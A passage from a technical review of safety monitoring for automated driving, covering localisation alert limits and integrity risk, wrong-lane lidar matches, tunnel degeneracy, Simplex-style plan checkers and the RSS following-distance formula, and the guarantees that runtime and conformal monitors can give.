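| Sideways alert limit | 0.57 m | 0.29 m |
| Alert limit along the road | 1.40 m | 0.29 m |
| Vertical alert limit | 1.30 m | 1.40 m |
| Heading alert limit | 1.5° | 0.5° |
| Sideways accuracy, 95% of the time | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |

The vertical limit ensures that the car can determine its level in a multi-level interchange. Local streets need tighter limits because they have narrower lanes and sharper turns. For comparison, Reid and colleagues give a vertical alert limit of 5 m for an aircraft landing on instruments.

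Their target failure rate for localisation is 10⁻⁸ per hour. They aimed to make roads about a hundred times safer, with 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, a rate similar to that of US airlines. They assumed that one failure in a hundred causes a fatal crash, which allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile, and assigned half of these to the driving system. They gave localisation a tenth of that half, 10⁻⁹ per mile, and rounded this to 10⁻⁸ per hour. At 85 mph, 10⁻⁹ per mile is 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the rounded target is stricter.

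Reid and colleagues support the hourly target by pointing out that it equals the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT. The comparison is fairly loose, because the ASIL D figure covers random hardware faults, and a matcher can pick the wrong position even when the hardware is working.

Their accuracy figures also depend on how they convert an hourly rate into a bell curve. They treat 10⁻⁸ as the probability of exceeding 5.73 standard deviations, so a limit of 0.57 m allows a standard deviation of 10 cm. This counts an hour of driving as a single random draw. If the error took a new, independent value every second, there would be 3,600 draws an hour. The limit would then have to be about seven standard deviations, which would allow a standard deviation of only 8 cm.

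*Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) calls these limits far too restrictive because they depend only on road geometry. Drifting over the outermost line of a highway may be harmless, while drifting into the next lane may not be. The paper proposes limits that depend on the type of boundary, the speed and the size of the gap in the adjacent lane.

The original limits are too lenient in one respect, however, because they leave no room for control error. Subtracting the 0.35 m of control error from the earlier example would reduce the freeway limit to 0.22 m and leave no margin on a local street. A slow car should stray less than that from its path, but it will still need some allowance.

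*Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) sets a target of 10⁻⁶ per hour for advanced driver assistance, a hundred times less strict. It also divides the error budget equally between localisation and the map, since even a car with a perfect position estimate will leave its lane if the map puts the lane in the wrong place.

### Checking satellites against one another

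Aircraft receivers detect faulty satellite signals with a consistency check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). With more than four satellites, the receiver has more measurements than unknowns. It computes the position that fits them best, then calculates what each measurement should have been at that position. The difference between the actual and expected measurement is the residual. The test statistic adds up the squared residuals, each divided by its normal standard deviation:

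q = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

Joerger and Pervan (2016) explain in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* that, with n measurements, m unknowns and independent Gaussian errors, q follows a chi-square distribution with n − m degrees of freedom when there is no fault. The designer picks an acceptable false alarm rate and uses this distribution to find the threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the threshold is −2 × ln(false alarm rate), so a rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a threshold of 23.0.

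Their simplest example has three measurements of a single quantity, which also leaves two degrees of freedom. Suppose the quantity is position along a line and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The best estimate is the average. Ignoring ordinary noise, three different faults would have these effects:

| Fault | Error in the average | q | Alarm at 23.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measurement is 3 m too long | 1.0 m | 24.0 | Yes |
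| One measurement is 2 m too long | 0.67 m | 10.7 | No |
| All three are 3 m too long | 3.0 m | 0 | No |

The most dangerous single fault is of medium size, because a larger one triggers the alarm and a smaller one barely shifts the position estimate. A protection level has to cover both ordinary noise and the worst fault that the test might miss. Joerger and Pervan show how to find that fault.

In the last row, the measurements agree on the wrong position, so the test passes whatever its threshold. The same happens when two detectors are compared and both miss the same pedestrian.

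Aviation methods rely on such combinations being rare. *An Improved RAIM Availability Assessment Method Based on the Characteristic Slope* calculates integrity risk separately for zero, one and two faulty satellites. If each of ten satellites independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty, two or more will be faulty at once about 4.5 times in a billion. But if each of ten signals on a city street had a 10% chance of being a reflection, two or more would be reflections about 26% of the time. The reflections would not always agree with one another, but the assumption of a single fault would not hold.

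A receiver needs five satellites to detect a fault in one of them, and six to identify the faulty one and drop it. These numbers are easier to reach now that receivers can use the American, European, Russian and Chinese systems together. Joerger and Pervan put the number of satellites visible across the four systems at 25 to 35, compared with five to ten for a single system. These counts assume an open sky, and a car between tall buildings will receive direct signals from far fewer satellites.

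### A confident match in the wrong lane

The protection level of 0.43 m rests on the assumption that one bell curve describes every error. Suppose the lidar matcher locks onto the neighbouring lane, 3.6 m away, and still reports a standard deviation of 8 cm. The error is then 45 standard deviations, which has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ under the bell curve. The protection level stays at 0.43 m and the car continues, now in the hazardously misleading case.

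The reported standard deviation can be small even when the position is wrong, because it typically reflects how quickly the fit gets worse as the lidar scan moves away from the chosen position. It doesn't show whether a position one lane over would fit just as well. A camera that checks the lane lines may not catch the error either, because a car that is off by exactly one lane width still appears to be in the middle of a lane. The camera system would have to count the lanes or detect a solid line where the map has a dashed one.

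A better calculation treats the wrong match as a separate event:

integrity risk ≤ P(wrong match) + P(right match) × P(error > alert limit, given a right match)

The bell curve gives only the last term. If the matcher picks the wrong place once in 100,000 attempts, the bound can't fall below 1 in 100,000, even if the correct matches are very precise.

### Calculating the risk of a wrong match

P(wrong match) is the hard part to find. Hassani and Joerger (2023), in *Analytical and Empirical Navigation Safety Evaluation of a Tightly Integrated Lidar/IMU*, call this an unsolved problem for methods that match a whole cloud of lidar points. They instead use a few distinct, mapped landmarks, such as poles or tree trunks.

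The software has to work out which pole is which, because poles, unlike satellites, don't broadcast a code that identifies them. Three landmarks can be assigned in 6 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. The usual method predicts where each landmark should appear, compares this with the measurement, and chooses the assignment with the smallest total difference after allowing for uncertainty. Joerger and Pervan had derived an upper bound on this method's risk of choosing wrongly, but the bound was often too pessimistic to be useful.

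*Data Association Using Innovation Projections for Landmark-Based Localization* (Joerger, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) improves on this method by using the direction, as well as the size, of the differences between expected and actual measurements. Mistaking two particular poles for each other changes these differences in a predictable way, so the software can calculate in advance the pattern each wrong assignment would produce. Random noise rarely produces the same pattern.

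An indoor test compared both methods on a small rover, with four cylinders as landmarks and an alert limit of 0.25 m. The older method's risk bound reached 1 in 10 within three seconds, while the new method's stayed below 1 in 100,000 throughout.

Both bounds were also tested on data from a 130-second urban drive, with an alert limit of 0.35 m. The older bound began to rise after about 30 seconds, at the first cluster of closely spaced landmarks, and rose again at a second cluster. The new bound was orders of magnitude lower. Between 40 and 60 seconds, temporary posts at roadworks disrupted the landmark detector, making the position much less certain. The system's own uncertainty estimate grew accordingly, so this reduced availability but not necessarily integrity.

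These are calculated bounds, not counts of missed failures, and 130 seconds is far too short to observe anything that happens once in 100,000 hours. The bounds also get worse with time because they include the risk of a wrong assignment at any update since the start. At ten updates a second, a one-in-a-billion chance of error per update becomes about 1 in 28,000 over an hour. To reach 10⁻⁸ per hour, a car would need a much lower chance of error per update, or an independent way to confirm its position and restart the calculation.

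Using more landmarks makes the position estimate more precise, but Hassani and Joerger report that the risk of confusing one with another grows rapidly in cluttered places. Using only the most distinctive landmarks reduces that risk but makes it harder to notice one that isn't on the map. They addressed this by adding inertial data, which improve predictions of the landmarks' positions, and the brightness of the lidar reflections, which can help distinguish a metal pole from a pedestrian. In a laboratory test, adding both lowered the risk bound by at least four orders of magnitude.

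Even when matches are correct, their errors do not follow a bell curve exactly. Hassani and Joerger measured lidar errors for 4,250 combinations of sensor and landmark position. The ordinary standard deviation of the distance errors was 3 cm, but large errors were much more common than a bell curve of that width would predict. They needed a curve with a standard deviation of 12 cm to cover 99.5% of the errors. For a single distance measurement, this raises 5.33 standard deviations from 0.16 m to 0.64 m. The sample is also too small to show how the errors behave at probabilities of one in ten million, so even the wider curve is an extrapolation at that level.

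### Tunnels and other featureless places

In a tunnel, the matcher may have only one plausible answer across the road and no useful answer along it. Engineers call this degeneracy, and a monitor can detect it from the geometry of the scan. In a common form of matching, each lidar point on a wall constrains the car's position only in the direction n perpendicular to that wall. Adding up the constraints gives a matrix:

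A = Σ n nᵀ

The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how strongly the scan constrains the vehicle's position in different directions. With 1,000 points on the side walls of a straight tunnel, the eigenvalue is 1,000 across the road and 0 along it. Ten more points from a sign facing the car raise the eigenvalue along the road to 10.

*DAMM-LOAM* (2025) describes two ways to use these values. One divides the largest by the smallest and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold, here 100. The other checks each direction separately, so it can also identify which direction is weak. Both methods need a threshold, and *Anti-Degeneracy Scheme for Lidar SLAM based on Particle Filter* (2025) criticises existing methods for relying on preset thresholds that may not suit rapidly changing surroundings. *LP-ICP* (2025) mentions a method that derives thresholds from a chi-square distribution, which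 makes the choice less arbitrary.

Once the monitor has identified the weak direction, the car can still use lidar for the others. *LiLi* (2026) tested this with a wheeled robot in a curved tunnel 260 m long, using wheel sensors for the weak direction. A standard lidar and inertial program with no protection against degeneracy failed as soon as the robot entered, and a monitor based on the eigenvalue approach lost the position at the tunnel's cluttered entrance. *DGV-DLIVO* (2026) adds camera data only in the direction where lidar can't determine the position.

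A car can rely on wheel sensors alone for only a limited distance. If they drift by 1% of the distance travelled, the error will reach Reid and colleagues' 1.40 m limit along the road after 140 m. The test routes in *Balancing Act* (2025) include an 840 m tunnel section, over which the same drift would reach 8.4 m. The car could still stay in its lane, but it might misjudge where an exit is.

Eigenvalues describe the fit only around the chosen position, so they do not reveal the wrong-lane error. In a tunnel with identical pillars, the fit can be sharp at every pillar, and a monitor can report strong constraints in every direction while the estimated position is off by one pillar.

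### Learned monitors and measured results

Because no formula covers whole-cloud matching, some researchers train a model to recognise bad matches. *Reliable-loc* (2024) lists several detectors of localisation failure, including two that use machine learning to judge whether sets of lidar points are misaligned. It still finds a noticeable gap in research on detecting lidar localisation failures.

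*Neural Error Covariance Estimation for Precise LiDAR Localization* (2025) trains a neural network to predict the uncertainty of each map match, so that the Kalman filter gives less weight to matches in difficult places. This improved accuracy by 2 cm, which is useful for ordinary driving, but average accuracy is a poor measure of rare, large errors. A better estimate of the standard deviation σ also doesn't account for the possibility of a match in the wrong lane.

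*Toward Precise Ambiguity Aware Cross Modality Global Self Localization* describes a system that tracks several candidate positions at once and estimates the probability that none of them is correct. On a public driving dataset, the system found the right position even when none of its initial guesses was close. A car could use this estimate as an alarm, provided that it is reliable in places unlike those used to develop the system.

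A direct test of a protection level is to count how often the true error exceeds it. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) ran this test with a wheeled robot, and its protection levels covered 100% of the errors in those runs. On a route across a lawn, the protection level from an earlier method, PALoc, no longer covered the error when the robot returned to its starting point.

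A system could also cover every error by always reporting a protection level of 10 m, but a car with a 0.5 m alert limit could then never drive. The paper therefore also compares the average width of the protection levels, and its own were narrower than PALoc's where both covered every error. The robot estimated its movement from lidar and inertial data without matching to a prepared map, so the test did not include the wrong-lane matches that are most dangerous for a car.

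## Checking the planned movement before it is carried out

The monitors described so far check the car's equipment or its perception of its surroundings. A car can also run a second, simpler program that tests the planner's chosen path and speed before the brakes and steering act on them. If the plan fails the test, the car follows a fallback plan, which may be just to brake in its lane.

Checking a plan before the vehicle carries it out is attractive because it is easier than making the plan. A planner has to account for progress, comfort, traffic law and what other drivers might do, and many planners now use neural networks to do it. A checker may only have to calculate whether the path comes too close to something, and a program that does this can be small enough for engineers to verify.

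### From Simplex to three channels

The arrangement comes from control engineering. In 1998 Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described the Simplex architecture as a way to upgrade control software safely while it was running, and *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still cites their paper. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues explain in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that the design pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify, and switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region.

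The car has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep it safe. The designer therefore defines a set of safe states and ensures that, from any of them, the backup can keep the car within the set. For a car approaching a parked lorry, these are the combinations of speed and distance from which it can still stop in time. The checker only has to test whether the backup could still stop the car after the next step of the plan.

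*SafetyNet* (2021) added a fallback layer of this kind to a machine-learned planner. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but increased passive driving by 29.5%. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) uses a series of fallbacks. If a new plan fails, the car can continue with the previous one, then switch to a prepared fail-safe path, and finally make an emergency stop. The system does not verify the emergency stop because there is no further fallback.

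Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance chips and software, calls its version Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The Primary and the Fallback are complete driving systems that each produce a path, while the Guardian only judges the Primary's path. The car follows the Primary's path if the Guardian accepts it and the Fallback's path if not. Mobileye says it uses this design because a majority vote among three systems works for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to brake, but not when one system proposes going left, another right and the third straight on.

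The design tolerates the failure of any one of its three components, so the vehicle follows a bad path only if two of them fail. If the Primary plans a bad path, the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback takes over. If the Guardian rejects a good path by mistake, the Fallback still has a good one.

Anyone can check that logic on paper, but finding out how often two channels fail together requires measurements. Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the probabilities for its separate sensor subsystems. This is true only if the subsystems fail independently, and Mobileye's online account gives no measurements to show that they do.

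BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the design behind its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A "comfort channel" normally drives the car using combined data from all the sensors. Separate safety checks based on camera, lidar and radar test whether the car is in a safe state, for example whether it is far enough from the vehicle ahead. If at least two checks fail, the car switches to a fallback path, so a phantom or missed object in a single check can't trigger an emergency stop or prevent a necessary one. According to the paper, its worked examples sacrifice some realism, particularly in their numbers, so they don't show how well the production car performs.

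### A safe following distance

A checker needs a rule for what counts as too close. The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at Mobileye. It turns the legal idea of a duty of care into formulas, starting with the rule that a driver should not hit someone from behind. For two cars travelling the same way in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

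d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- **d:** the gap between the front of the following car and the back of the car ahead
- **v₁ and v₂:** the speeds of the following car and the car ahead
- **ρ:** the following car's response time
- **a:** the most that the following car may accelerate during the response time
- **b:** the least that it will brake afterwards
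- **B:** the hardest that the car ahead will brake

The formula describes a bad moment, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can just as the following car is speeding up. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The following car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m during its response time, by the end of which it is doing 21 m/s. It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 m to stop. The car ahead stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m, so

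d = 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m

At 20 m/s this is a gap of about two seconds, which is what many human drivers learn to keep. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, though:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The response takes 1 s | 56.5 m |
| The following car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| The car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The car ahead can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

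A design that must be safe whatever the car ahead does has to use the last row, which treats every moving car as if it were already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic could not flow with gaps that large. They argue that regulators should set the values, since these determine what one driver may reasonably assume about another.

### What the proof establishes

If the gap falls below *d*, RSS requires a "proper response". During the response time, the following car may accelerate at no more than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car ahead.

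The proof is by induction. The car sets off with a safe gap. The gap would have to become unsafe before the car could hit anything, and the proper response begins at that moment. The formula guarantees enough room for this response to end without a collision, either with a safe gap or with the car stopped. A stopped car may not set off again until the gap is safe, so the same argument applies to the next stretch of driving. With several cars nearby, the checker can calculate a limit for each and apply the strictest.

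*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to these rules, with separate models for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other. This is good evidence that the mathematics is right, but the result holds only if the car's own brakes deliver 4 m/s² on whatever surface it is driving on, its software responds within half a second, and the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than 8 m/s². If the car ahead braked at 10 m/s² when the gap was 40.4 m, the following car could run out of room 5 m before stopping and hit it at 23 km/h.

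The proof also doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't stop other vehicles from driving into it, so RSS is meant only to ensure that the car never causes an accident. Mobileye's target of "zero events" for driving decisions therefore means that those decisions should cause no accidents, and Mobileye counts perception failures separately.

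### When the measured distance is wrong

The proof also assumes that the distances and speeds in the formula are correct. Suppose the car ahead is 35 m away but perception places it at 45 m. The checker compares 45 m with the required 40.4 m and accepts a plan to stay at 20 m/s, although the real gap is more than 5 m too short.

If the car ahead now brakes at 8 m/s², it stops 60 m ahead of the following car's current position. With the 10 m error still present, the checker triggers the response in time to stop within 70 m. In the worst case the formula allows, the following car brakes at 4 m/s² and still needs another 10 m to stop when it hits the car ahead, so it hits at √(2 × 4 × 10) = 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h. Braking at 6 m/s² would avoid this crash, so the formula's cautious assumptions can make up for some perception errors. But braking that hard may not be possible on a wet road.

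The planner and the checker both fail here because they use the same wrong distance. It would be worse if the perception system had not detected the car at all. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes that have public investigation reports. In each crash, the perception system had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it.

### Margins and separate perception

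The cheapest remedy, which needs no new hardware, is to add the largest expected perception error to the required distance. Allowing for a 10 m error raises the requirement to 50.4 m, so the check would reject the plan in the example. It also lengthens the gap to 2.5 seconds, and the car has to slow down again whenever another driver moves into that space.

A smaller margin rejects fewer safe movements but may not cover the error. In their tests, Bansal, Kim and colleagues allow measured distances to be too long by up to 10 cm plus 5% of the true value. That margin would raise the required distance to only 42.5 m, so the false reading of 45 m would still pass. Adding a margin also doesn't help if a car is missing from the list.

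A checker with its own perception channel can catch objects that the main channel misses, unless both miss the same one. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several ways of doing this. With one simplified safety channel, any phantom object in that channel can trigger the fallback. Combining the channel's data with the main perception system's reduces this problem, but the two systems may become intertwined during development and lose some independence. Another design adds two different safety channels beside the main one, which gives more chances to detect a danger but needs more sensors, computing and testing. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) goes further and announces two completely separate self-driving systems.

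The checker can also work from raw lidar points, without a neural network. In *Perception Simplex*, it follows each vertical column of points outward from the car and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, and a jump of more than 10 degrees marks an obstacle. The program doesn't classify the obstacle, so it could detect a pedestrian in a dark coat who looks nothing like a neural network's training images, unless the coat absorbs so much light that none is reflected back to the sensor.

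Because the method is simple geometry, Bansal, Kim and colleagues could prove how tall an obstacle has to be for the program to detect it at a given distance. Putting that distance into the stopping condition from the dusk example gives a maximum safe speed:

v = √((bL)² + 2bD) − bL

Here b is the car's braking deceleration, L is the delay before it brakes, and D is the distance at which detection is guaranteed, minus a safety margin. For obstacles at least 0.75 m tall, the simulated car's speed limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), which implies a D of about 21 m. That calculation assumed braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of only 0.01 s. With the RSS example's braking of 4 m/s² and delay of 0.5 s, the limit would be about 40 km/h.

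The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public Waymo dataset. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, and the automatic evaluation counted 163 of them as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the program had split into several boxes, leaving no real misses. The result is promising, but there were far fewer than 7,565 independent tests because many labels show the same vehicle in successive frames.

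The method needs little computing time, about 40 milliseconds per scan on one core of an embedded processor, but the car must have a lidar. By the paper's rule of thumb, a lidar that reaches 100 m in clear air reaches only 10 m in haze and 1 m in dense fog. The proof covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it gives no guarantee for a pedestrian crossing the road.

The checker in *Perception Simplex* may also brake needlessly. It has no lane information and can respond to a missed obstacle only with a full stop, so it may stop for a car parked safely in the next lane. The 2026 version, *Synergistic Simplex*, gives the checker the lane lines detected by the neural network. The car then brakes only for obstacles in its own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. If the planner allows it, the checker also sends it the position of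 a missed obstacle so that it can propose a way around the obstacle before the car brakes.

Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane lines preserves the original guarantee if lane detection is correct and independent of obstacle detection. That independence is questionable in their test system, where one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. They treat the outputs as independent because neither feeds the other, but a fault in the shared part of the network could corrupt both. They calculate that if both fail, the risk can be higher than with the older checker, but no higher than with no checker.

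### Checkers beside end-to-end networks

An end-to-end network turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how Tesla scrapped its older, modular code for this approach and how Wayve, a British developer, trains a single model for the whole driving task. A checker can test a path regardless of what produced it, but a rule like RSS needs distances and speeds. A pure end-to-end network may never output these, so the designer has to get them from another source.

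Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that generates possible paths, explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and "signals for trajectory validation". A separate onboard validation layer then verifies the paths. If that layer relies on the model's signals, a pedestrian whom the model misses could be missing from both the plan and the check. Waymo does not say whether the layer has its own perception.

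Waymo calls this layer independent in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) and says it checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The company also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, justified the caution to Axios by saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). That is a good reason to have a checker, but the same concern applies to any learned parts of the checker. The limits may be fixed rules, but the case for Simplex depends on a checker simple enough to verify. Waymo has not published how it verifies this checker or how often the checker rejects a path.

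NVIDIA describes a clearer separation, pairing an end-to-end network with a second set of software that has its own safety-certified perception and planning. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components.

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this two-part design for driver assistance. Kani highlights the car's top score for 2025 from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. That score covers the whole vehicle, including how well it protects people in a crash, so it is weak evidence of how well the checker works. Kani does not explain how the car chooses between the two sets of software when they disagree.

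## What a monitor can and cannot guarantee

A plan checker can be proven to keep the car from ever hitting the vehicle ahead, provided that perception measures the gap correctly. No such proof exists for monitors of perception, but researchers have worked out several weaker guarantees. Some are logical guarantees about what can be concluded from a record of the drive so far. Others are statistical and limit how often a monitor will be wrong on average.

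### What a finite record can settle

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that studies how to check a running system against a formal rule. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a monitor can give three verdicts: the run satisfies the rule, the run violates it, or the record so far doesn't settle the matter. A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" holds however the run continues.

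A rule covers the whole run, but the monitor has only a record of what has already happened, so many records are not enough to determine whether the run obeys the rule. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) calls a finite record bad if every continuation of it breaks the rule, and good if every continuation obeys it. A rule is monitorable if every finite record can be extended to a finite record that is good or bad.

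Every violation of a safety property shows up in some finite record, and so does every satisfaction of a co-safety property. The symbol ◇ below means "at some point from now on".

| Rule | In symbols | Type | Can a monitor detect a violation? | Can it confirm success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car never hits anything | □ ¬hit | Safety | Yes | No |
| The car stops eventually | ◇ stopped | Co-safety | No | Yes |
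| The car stops within 10 seconds | ◇≤10 s stopped | Both | Yes | Yes |
| The lidar never falls silent for good | □◇ report | Neither | No | No |

The last rule is not monitorable, because the lidar might still send another report after an hour of silence, or might stop forever after sending one. Engineers avoid the problem by adding a deadline. For example, a heartbeat check that requires a message every 100 milliseconds is a safety property.

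The first rule is monitorable, but a monitor can never confirm it. After a million hours without a collision the verdict is still open.

"Monitorable" also has looser definitions. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), a rule is "good monitorable" if at least one good record exists. One example is the rule "the start-up test passes at the next step, or the lidar never falls silent for good". The monitor can confirm this rule as soon as the test passes, but if the test fails, no later record will settle it. The rule meets the looser definition, but Bollig classes rules of this form as not monitorable.

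### Why certainty comes too late

According to Bauer, a monitor can detect the violation of a safety property as soon as the system enters the bad state. Detection can't be faster than that, but for the rule "the car never hits anything", the bad state is the collision. A moment earlier, the rule hasn't yet been violated, because logic alone still allows the car to stop instantly.

A monitor can reach a verdict sooner if it uses a model of the car's physics to rule out physically impossible futures. If the brakes can't deliver more than 8 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs at least 25 m to stop. If a person is lying 24 m ahead and there is no room to steer around them, the monitor can predict a collision with certainty more than a second before it happens. By then the collision is unavoidable, and braking can only reduce the impact speed.

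An alarm can therefore prevent a crash only if something earlier triggers it. The monitor can check a stricter rule that the car will break first, such as "the car can always stop before the nearest obstacle". The safe following distance in RSS works this way. The monitor can detect a breach of the stricter rule with certainty, but most breaches will not end in a crash. Alternatively, the monitor can predict the crash itself, but some predictions will be wrong.

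All this assumes that the monitor observes everything the rule mentions. Bollig also considers errors that the monitor can't observe directly, and three of the examples translate easily to a car:

- If a visible symptom always follows the error within two steps, the monitor can detect every error by a known deadline.
- If a symptom always follows but may take any length of time, the monitor will detect every error eventually, but there is no deadline it can promise to meet.
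- If the record looks the same with and without the error, no monitor can detect it, however clever the method.

If every detector misses a pedestrian, the monitor cannot detect the error until the impact. A guarantee that the monitor will eventually detect an error is also not much use when the car has only half a second to respond.

### Bounding the average number of mistakes

The diagnosability of a diagnostic graph is a worst-case guarantee, and it drops to zero when tests can pass or fail unpredictably. Antonante and colleagues therefore also derive a statistical bound. A mistake here is a failure mode that the monitor marks wrongly, whether by missing it or by raising a false alarm. With probability at least 1 − δ,

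future average ≤ average on test data + N × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where N is the number of failure modes and n is the number of labelled test samples. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true average.

The Apollo experiment had 16 failure modes and 165 test snapshots. The factor graph's accuracy of 93.3% corresponds to about 1.1 mistakes per snapshot. At 95% confidence, the bound's second term adds 1.7, for a total of about 2.8. That term shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 0.01 mistakes would take about 4.7 million labelled snapshots.

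The samples must also be independent and come from the same distribution as future driving. The experiment took a snapshot every 0.3 seconds in a few simulated scenarios. Neighbouring snapshots are nearly identical, so 165 of them provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

Antonante and colleagues then derive a probability that the number of mistakes in a single snapshot stays below a limit, but this doesn't follow from their theorem about averages. A monitor that makes no mistakes in half of all snapshots and two in the other half averages one mistake per snapshot, yet it exceeds a limit of 1.5 half the time, however much data the engineers collect. The theorem is still valid, but it gives a missed pedestrian the same weight as a misclassified bin.

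### Calibrating an alarm on recorded failures

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, bound the miss rate itself. Their method starts from any score that is meant to be higher when the situation is more dangerous. (They use a safety score, which runs the other way.) In its simplest form the procedure is:

1. Collect M recorded failures that played no part in designing the score.
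2. Compute the score that the monitor would have had in each case.
3. Set the alarm threshold at the lowest of these M scores.
4. On the road, raise an alarm whenever the score is at or above the threshold.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a new failure occurs, which makes M + 1 failures in all. If the new one is no different in kind from the recorded ones, each of the M + 1 is equally likely to have the lowest score. The monitor misses the new failure only if its score is lower than all the others. So

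probability of a miss ≤ 1 / (M + 1)

With 99 recorded failures the bound is 1%, and with 9,999 it is 0.01%. Engineers who have more recorded failures than the minimum can set a higher threshold, which reduces false alarms. If they set it at the k-th lowest score, the bound is k / (M + 1), where M is the number of recorded failures. With 999 failures, they can use the tenth lowest score and still have a bound of 1%.

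With fewer than 99 failures, a monitor can only guarantee 1% by raising alarms regardless of the score. Luo and colleagues prove this for methods that use only the ranking of the scores. For a target miss rate ε,

false alarm rate ≥ 1 − (M + 1) × ε

With 49 recorded failures and a 1% target, the monitor must raise an alarm in at least half of all safe situations. The recommended number of failures in practice is about 50% above the minimum, or roughly 150 for a 1% target.

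The method was tested as a warning system for drivers on two public datasets of real driving, nuScenes and one from Lyft. A standard program predicted where other road users would go, and the score depended on how close they would come to the car. Most of the experiments used about 50 dangerous examples. With a 5% target, the miss rate on nuScenes stayed below the bound, and the false alarm rate was below 1% in many set-ups. That's impressive for so little data, but at one decision a second, a 1% false alarm rate still means 36 false alarms an hour.

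### What the conformal bound leaves out

The proof works for any score, although a useless one will produce constant alarms. It assumes that new failures resemble the recorded ones. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, and it means that shuffling a new failure in among the recorded ones doesn't change the probabilities. Unforeseen threats, which concern Dang and colleagues, break this assumption. A software update can also break it, because the new version may fail in different ways.

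Luo and colleagues reply that the method needs so few examples that engineers can collect a fresh set when conditions change. This is reasonable if dangerous situations are common, as in their driver-warning test. If a driverless car has one dangerous perception failure every 1,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need about ten days to collect 99 failures and nearly three years to collect 9,999. Somebody would also have to recognise every failure, including those that set off no alarm and caused no crash. Otherwise the threshold would be fitted only to the conspicuous failures. Simulation can produce thousands of failures overnight, but engineers then have to show that simulated failures resemble real ones.

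The bound is also an average over conditions. Suppose a tenth of all failures happen at dusk, and a monitor misses one in ten of those but catches all the others. Its overall miss rate is 1%, which satisfies the bound, but its miss rate at dusk is 10%. Calibrating separately for dusk would fix this, but it would require 99 recorded failures at dusk, and another 99 for every other condition that matters.

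The 1% is also an average over calibration sets, so it includes the luck of which 99 failures the engineers happened to record. If the failures are independent, there is a 37% chance that the resulting threshold misses more than 1% of future failures, and a 14% chance that it misses more than 2%. Luo and colleagues estimate that a guarantee about one particular threshold takes a number of failures proportional to 1/ε², or about 15,000 for 1% at 95% confidence. The simple rule above needs far fewer, because its threshold misses more than 1% of future failures only if none of the M recorded failures is among the lowest-scoring 1% of all failures. The chance of that is 0.99 to the power M, which falls below 5% at M = 299.

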